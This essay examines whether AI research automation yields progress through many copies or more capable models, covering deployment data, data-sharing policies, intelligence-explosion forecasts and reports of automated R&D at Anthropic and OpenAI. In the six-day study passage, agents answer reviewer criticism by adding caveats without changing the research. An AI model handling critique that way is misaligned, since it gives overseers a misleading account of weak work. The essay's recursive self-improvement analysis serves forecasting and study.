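Reed directs this argument at people who expect automated research to produce superintelligence in isolation. He regards learning from deployment as the only route to superintelligence. His argument therefore supports the scale claim's emphasis on experience and denies that a brilliant isolated learner could do without it.

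Jackson and colleagues provide some support from practice. They work with both simulated programming tasks and real users, and say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Reed also cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. But he admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and he does not measure how many jobs it covers.

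The third step is the weakest, because although no learner could succeed without any data, few jobs require starting with none. Reed remarks that no equivalent of GitHub exists for raising a company's second large round of investment. Yet every year founders do this for the first time, using what they know about people, money and their own business. A system that generalised as well as they do would perhaps need only as much practice as they need. It might learn a new job within months, and its copies could then share the skill. Better sample efficiency can't replace practice altogether, but it could make the practice period much shorter than Reed suggests.

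Reed considers a version of this reply in which automated researchers design an excellent method of continual learning in isolation, and their system then learns quickly once released. He answers that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one. Results since his essay are partly evidence against this answer. By November 2026, the best models were solving ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, and developers can generate similar games without deploying anything. Models can therefore probably learn some general skill at exploring and testing ideas from artificial practice. But each game clearly shows when a level is complete, and Reed's point is strongest for work where only customers, voters or patients can show whether an attempt succeeded.

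Developers can also do some of the deployment in their own businesses. Reed accepts that AI companies use their own AI for programming and some legal and marketing work, and that they could build factories and record their workers. He considers this another way of taking part in the economy, with the same delays and costs.

### Who controls the experience

If a developer's data comes from deployment, customers can decide how much of it the developer gets. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on what individual Copilot users type and receive, unless they opt out. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise customers from this. It also says that it doesn't train on the stored contents of private projects, although it may use exchanges that occur while someone is working on one. According to The Decoder's *GitHub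 will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's product chief says that training on data from Microsoft's own employees had already raised acceptance rates.

Cursor's Privacy Mode prevents anyone from training on a user's code. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, teams have it on by default and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Some organisations add their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code only if they disable training and get written approval in advance.

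These rules reduce s, the share of experience that every copy can use. Individual users and small projects contribute the most, while large organisations withhold the specialised work that is also missing from public text. Reed thinks holders of such data have more bargaining power than they realise. He suggests that AI companies may respond by entering whole industries themselves, to own the experience their systems gather. That would also answer the puzzle in Sutskever's exchange with Patel, because a company can assign a copy to every job only if somebody gives it access.

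A customer might still allow copies to learn from one another inside its own organisation. An insurer with 200 AI claims handlers could pool everything they learned without sending any of it to the developer. But 200 copies at one thousandth of human sample efficiency would need two and a half years to learn what a new employee learns in six months. The more customers restrict the sharing of their data, the smaller the groups of copies that can pool it, and the more each copy has to learn for itself.

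## Automated AI research: many researchers or better ones

An AI company's own research department is the one workplace where no customer can withhold the data. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress usually start there. If AI systems could do AI research, a company could run many of them at once, and together they might design a system individually better than any of them. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more hardware.

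In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the research non-profit Forethought, describes a company that builds a system able to do research as well as a top human scientist, then runs thousands or millions of copies. Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers produce the biggest innovations today, so the copies would increase that number enormously. Each generation of systems could then design the next, and he estimates that capabilities might grow a thousandfold in a year. A study based on interviews with AI researchers gave a more modest estimate, that the pace of progress would increase between 2 and 20 times.

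### Parity with human researchers

Davidson's scenario begins with copies that each equal a top scientist. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) starts from an earlier milestone, parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers using no AI developed after 2020. Forethought guesses that the AI systems and researchers together might make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because each group is good at things the other does badly.

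If a million fast copies only equal a few thousand people, each copy must be worse than a person at something important. Forethought expects the copies to be worse at sample efficiency and generalisation, where models are weakest now. They would outnumber the human staff, work faster and know more, but would need much more data to learn anything new.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some reason to doubt this, since the best models now learn its small games in about as many actions as people do. But a research technique takes far longer to master than a small game, and researchers get no signal when they have understood one.

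### The paradigm tax

Today's models know current methods extremely well. For example, they learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the original paper. If AI systems invent a successor, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers might be enough for a human expert, but not for a system that learns poorly from a few examples. AI could therefore match people at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using the ones it invents. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

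To deal with the tax, a company could have its systems write millions of varied examples of the new technique in use. It could also improve how well the systems learn from few examples, or from text they have just read. Both take time and computing power, and AI-written text often teaches a model less than human writing does. The company would leave some promising techniques unused because they wouldn't be worth the extra time and computing power.

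Forethought expects a second slowdown once training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, a company can improve its data by paying experts or by building exercises from software that people have written. Beyond that level, AI systems must produce better examples than any they have seen, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. Forethought says developers are already close to this level in many areas. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

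Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose that each round of improvement would otherwise take two-thirds as long as the one before:

| Round | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
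| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

If the handicap stays at 50%, each round is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the last column, the handicap compounds, multiplying the length of successive rounds by 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and the acceleration disappears.

The argument therefore depends on the handicap not growing quickly. It might grow, because AI's first new technique will build mostly on ideas people have written about, while its fifth may build on four that no person has explained. It might also shrink, because better learning methods would reduce the handicap in all later work. Forethought expects it to disappear once systems learn as efficiently as people.

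### Data efficiency as a result of the explosion

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a similar order of events in AI 2027. One of them summarised it in a comment: "Data efficiency comes later, downstream of the intelligence explosion." At the start of 2027 in their scenario, AI systems are about as data-efficient as those of 2025, when the scenario was published. Thousands of copies then work on data efficiency, and by the end of the year they have produced systems that learn from less data than people do.

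A reader asked whether the scenario needed agents that learn poorly to design successors that learn well. When one of the writers confirmed that it did, the reader said he would probably bet against it. Whether poor learners can invent a good learner is the main point of disagreement about copies and quality. If they can, a company can get quality by buying enough copies; otherwise, extra copies will mostly refine current methods.

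Forethought gives several reasons to think they can. Like Sutskever, it takes humans as proof that efficient learning is possible, and adds that a company could look for a method by trying many approaches at once. Models already learn far more efficiently from text in their prompt than from training, and this ability could improve a lot. Systems could also get more from each real example by practising on artificial ones, as EfficientZero does.

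Reed objected that researchers working only inside a data centre couldn't tell whether such a method would work on real jobs. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both. The transformer was first used to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and keep the versions that transferred.

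These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will work there with little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games for each game it learned, and transformers need very large datasets for images too. The human brain is better evidence, though it is a single case. It evolved for a very different life and can still learn mathematics from a few textbooks.

Once such a method exists, collecting data for it could be quick. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year, although companies might refuse to share their data.

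### What extra researchers add

Both versions of this story rely on very many copies, but research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. By Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work has to happen in sequence, even unlimited copies can make the whole project at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the sequential part includes waiting for a training run to finish before deciding what to try next.

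Economists often use a different formula, in which output grows as a power of the number of researchers. The power is below 1 because people duplicate each other's work and try the best ideas first. If it is one half, output grows as the square root of headcount:

| Researchers, compared with today | Speed if 10% is sequential | Output under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 3.2 times |
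| 100 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Neither the 10% nor the square root was measured. Running the copies faster would speed up sequential thinking and writing but wouldn't shorten a training run.

Could copies that never become any cleverer still produce an explosion? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones that helps to answer this. In a simple form,

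growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power to train. L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run each copy, so that L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at about 1. A ratio of 1 is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, and the estimate is too rough to show which side the true value is on.

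### Scarce experiments and research judgement

The calculation so far counts only researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments. Davidson calls limited computing power the strongest objection to his scenario, though he worries that capable systems might find ways to get more from each experiment.

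Greenblatt has suggested a formula for the combined effect, which Kwa (2026) uses in a note for METR, a group that measures AI capabilities:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If 100 times as many researchers produce ten times the output, and computing power stays fixed, research speeds up by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. The same exponent makes an explosion driven only by copies less likely, because progress would accelerate only if 0.55 × λ were larger than β. It would not be larger if λ and β are about equal.

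Some improvements also work only in larger training runs. Forethought says progress might be half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing, and accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is in constant demand. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for it.

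When experiments are scarce, researchers' judgement matters more than how many of them there are. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a year and one idea in twenty works. It will make about five discoveries, whether 100 or 10,000 researchers propose the ideas. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in five, the same number of experiments will produce about 20. Extra copies of an AI researcher could help choose between ideas, but only if they can recognise the good ones.

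### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

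Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. A month later, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the September figures.

The index measures how independently Claude works, which is closer to individual ability than to the number of agents. But Anthropic used more agents as the models improved, so the figures can't separate the two. They also don't measure how much faster research is going. In April, Anthropic said that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. That was before the August figures, so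 the effect may have grown since.

Kwa shows how a company can write far more code without doubling its progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half didn't speed up, a standard economic formula gives

increase in researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 times the researcher output then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, since computing power matters too. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. AI may also write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which would make the true gain smaller.

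Human code review has already become a constraint. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it, and called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, a ratio that measures running time rather than output. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did, and people still chose research priorities and decided which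 results to pursue.

Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

Judgement seems to be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing a good next step is easier than directing a whole project, because somebody else has already chosen the question and done the earlier work.

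### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

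The agents did all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Yet the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ones on the basis of small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

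More copies would probably not have helped these projects succeed. The agents could already start helper agents, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A hundred separate attempts at each question might have produced one good paper, but someone would have had to find it. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the human experts broadly agreed. Because none of the drafts was good, we can't tell from the study whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. If it can, a company could use it to choose between many attempts or to train a better researcher.

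The study covers only two papers, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from steadily improving a known score, which agents already do well.

### Tasks that a program can score

Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments of this second kind. In one, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed a limited human baseline. In another, a large automated search cut the training time of a small language model below a human baseline. Both are good examples of many attempts producing better AI, because a program could score every attempt and keep the successful ones.

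How far such a search can go may depend on the model. Cunningham and Shetty compare it to picking apples. Each generation of agents quickly picks the improvements within its reach, and further copies then find little until a stronger model arrives. If the comparison is right, a million copies of one model would mainly reach that model's limit sooner. They cite a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human idea, a new way of adjusting the weights, saved 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Their analysis dates from spring 2026, and later agents may do better.

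### How many copies is a better model worth?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether better models are improving AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

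(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1

They put the first term at about 1, as above, and the last at about 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude, up from little or no clear gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop falls short of the threshold even with a fourfold gain, which is probably an overestimate.

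That average could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every 4.5 points. If the latest doubling took fewer points than that, the threshold may already have been crossed. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that a system can start to amplify its own progress before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without this feedback.

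The same economic model gives a rough exchange rate between copies and quality:

effective AI researchers = number of copies × e^(γ × index points)

Older estimates imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra index point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to having two to four times as many copies. On these figures, a company would gain at least as much by using better algorithms to train a more capable model as by using them to run twice as many copies of the old one.

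The exchange rate probably undervalues quality on hard problems. It implies that between 11 and 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could replace one copy of Opus 4.8, which may be true for routine experiments with a clear score. But the formula assumes that enough copies can make up for any difference in ability. That assumption can fail, as it did for the weak models that solved nothing in 10,000 attempts at programming problems.

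Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI systems could become much better at writing efficient code and tuning training runs while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. Even in AI research, Amdahl's law limits the gain if AI improves only some of the steps in training.

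A system trying only to raise a test score might remove this limit by finding a highly sample-efficient method that lets models keep learning after deployment. Cunningham and colleagues give this as an example of how narrow progress could quickly become broad. AI 2027 expects thousands of poor learners working together to make the same discovery.
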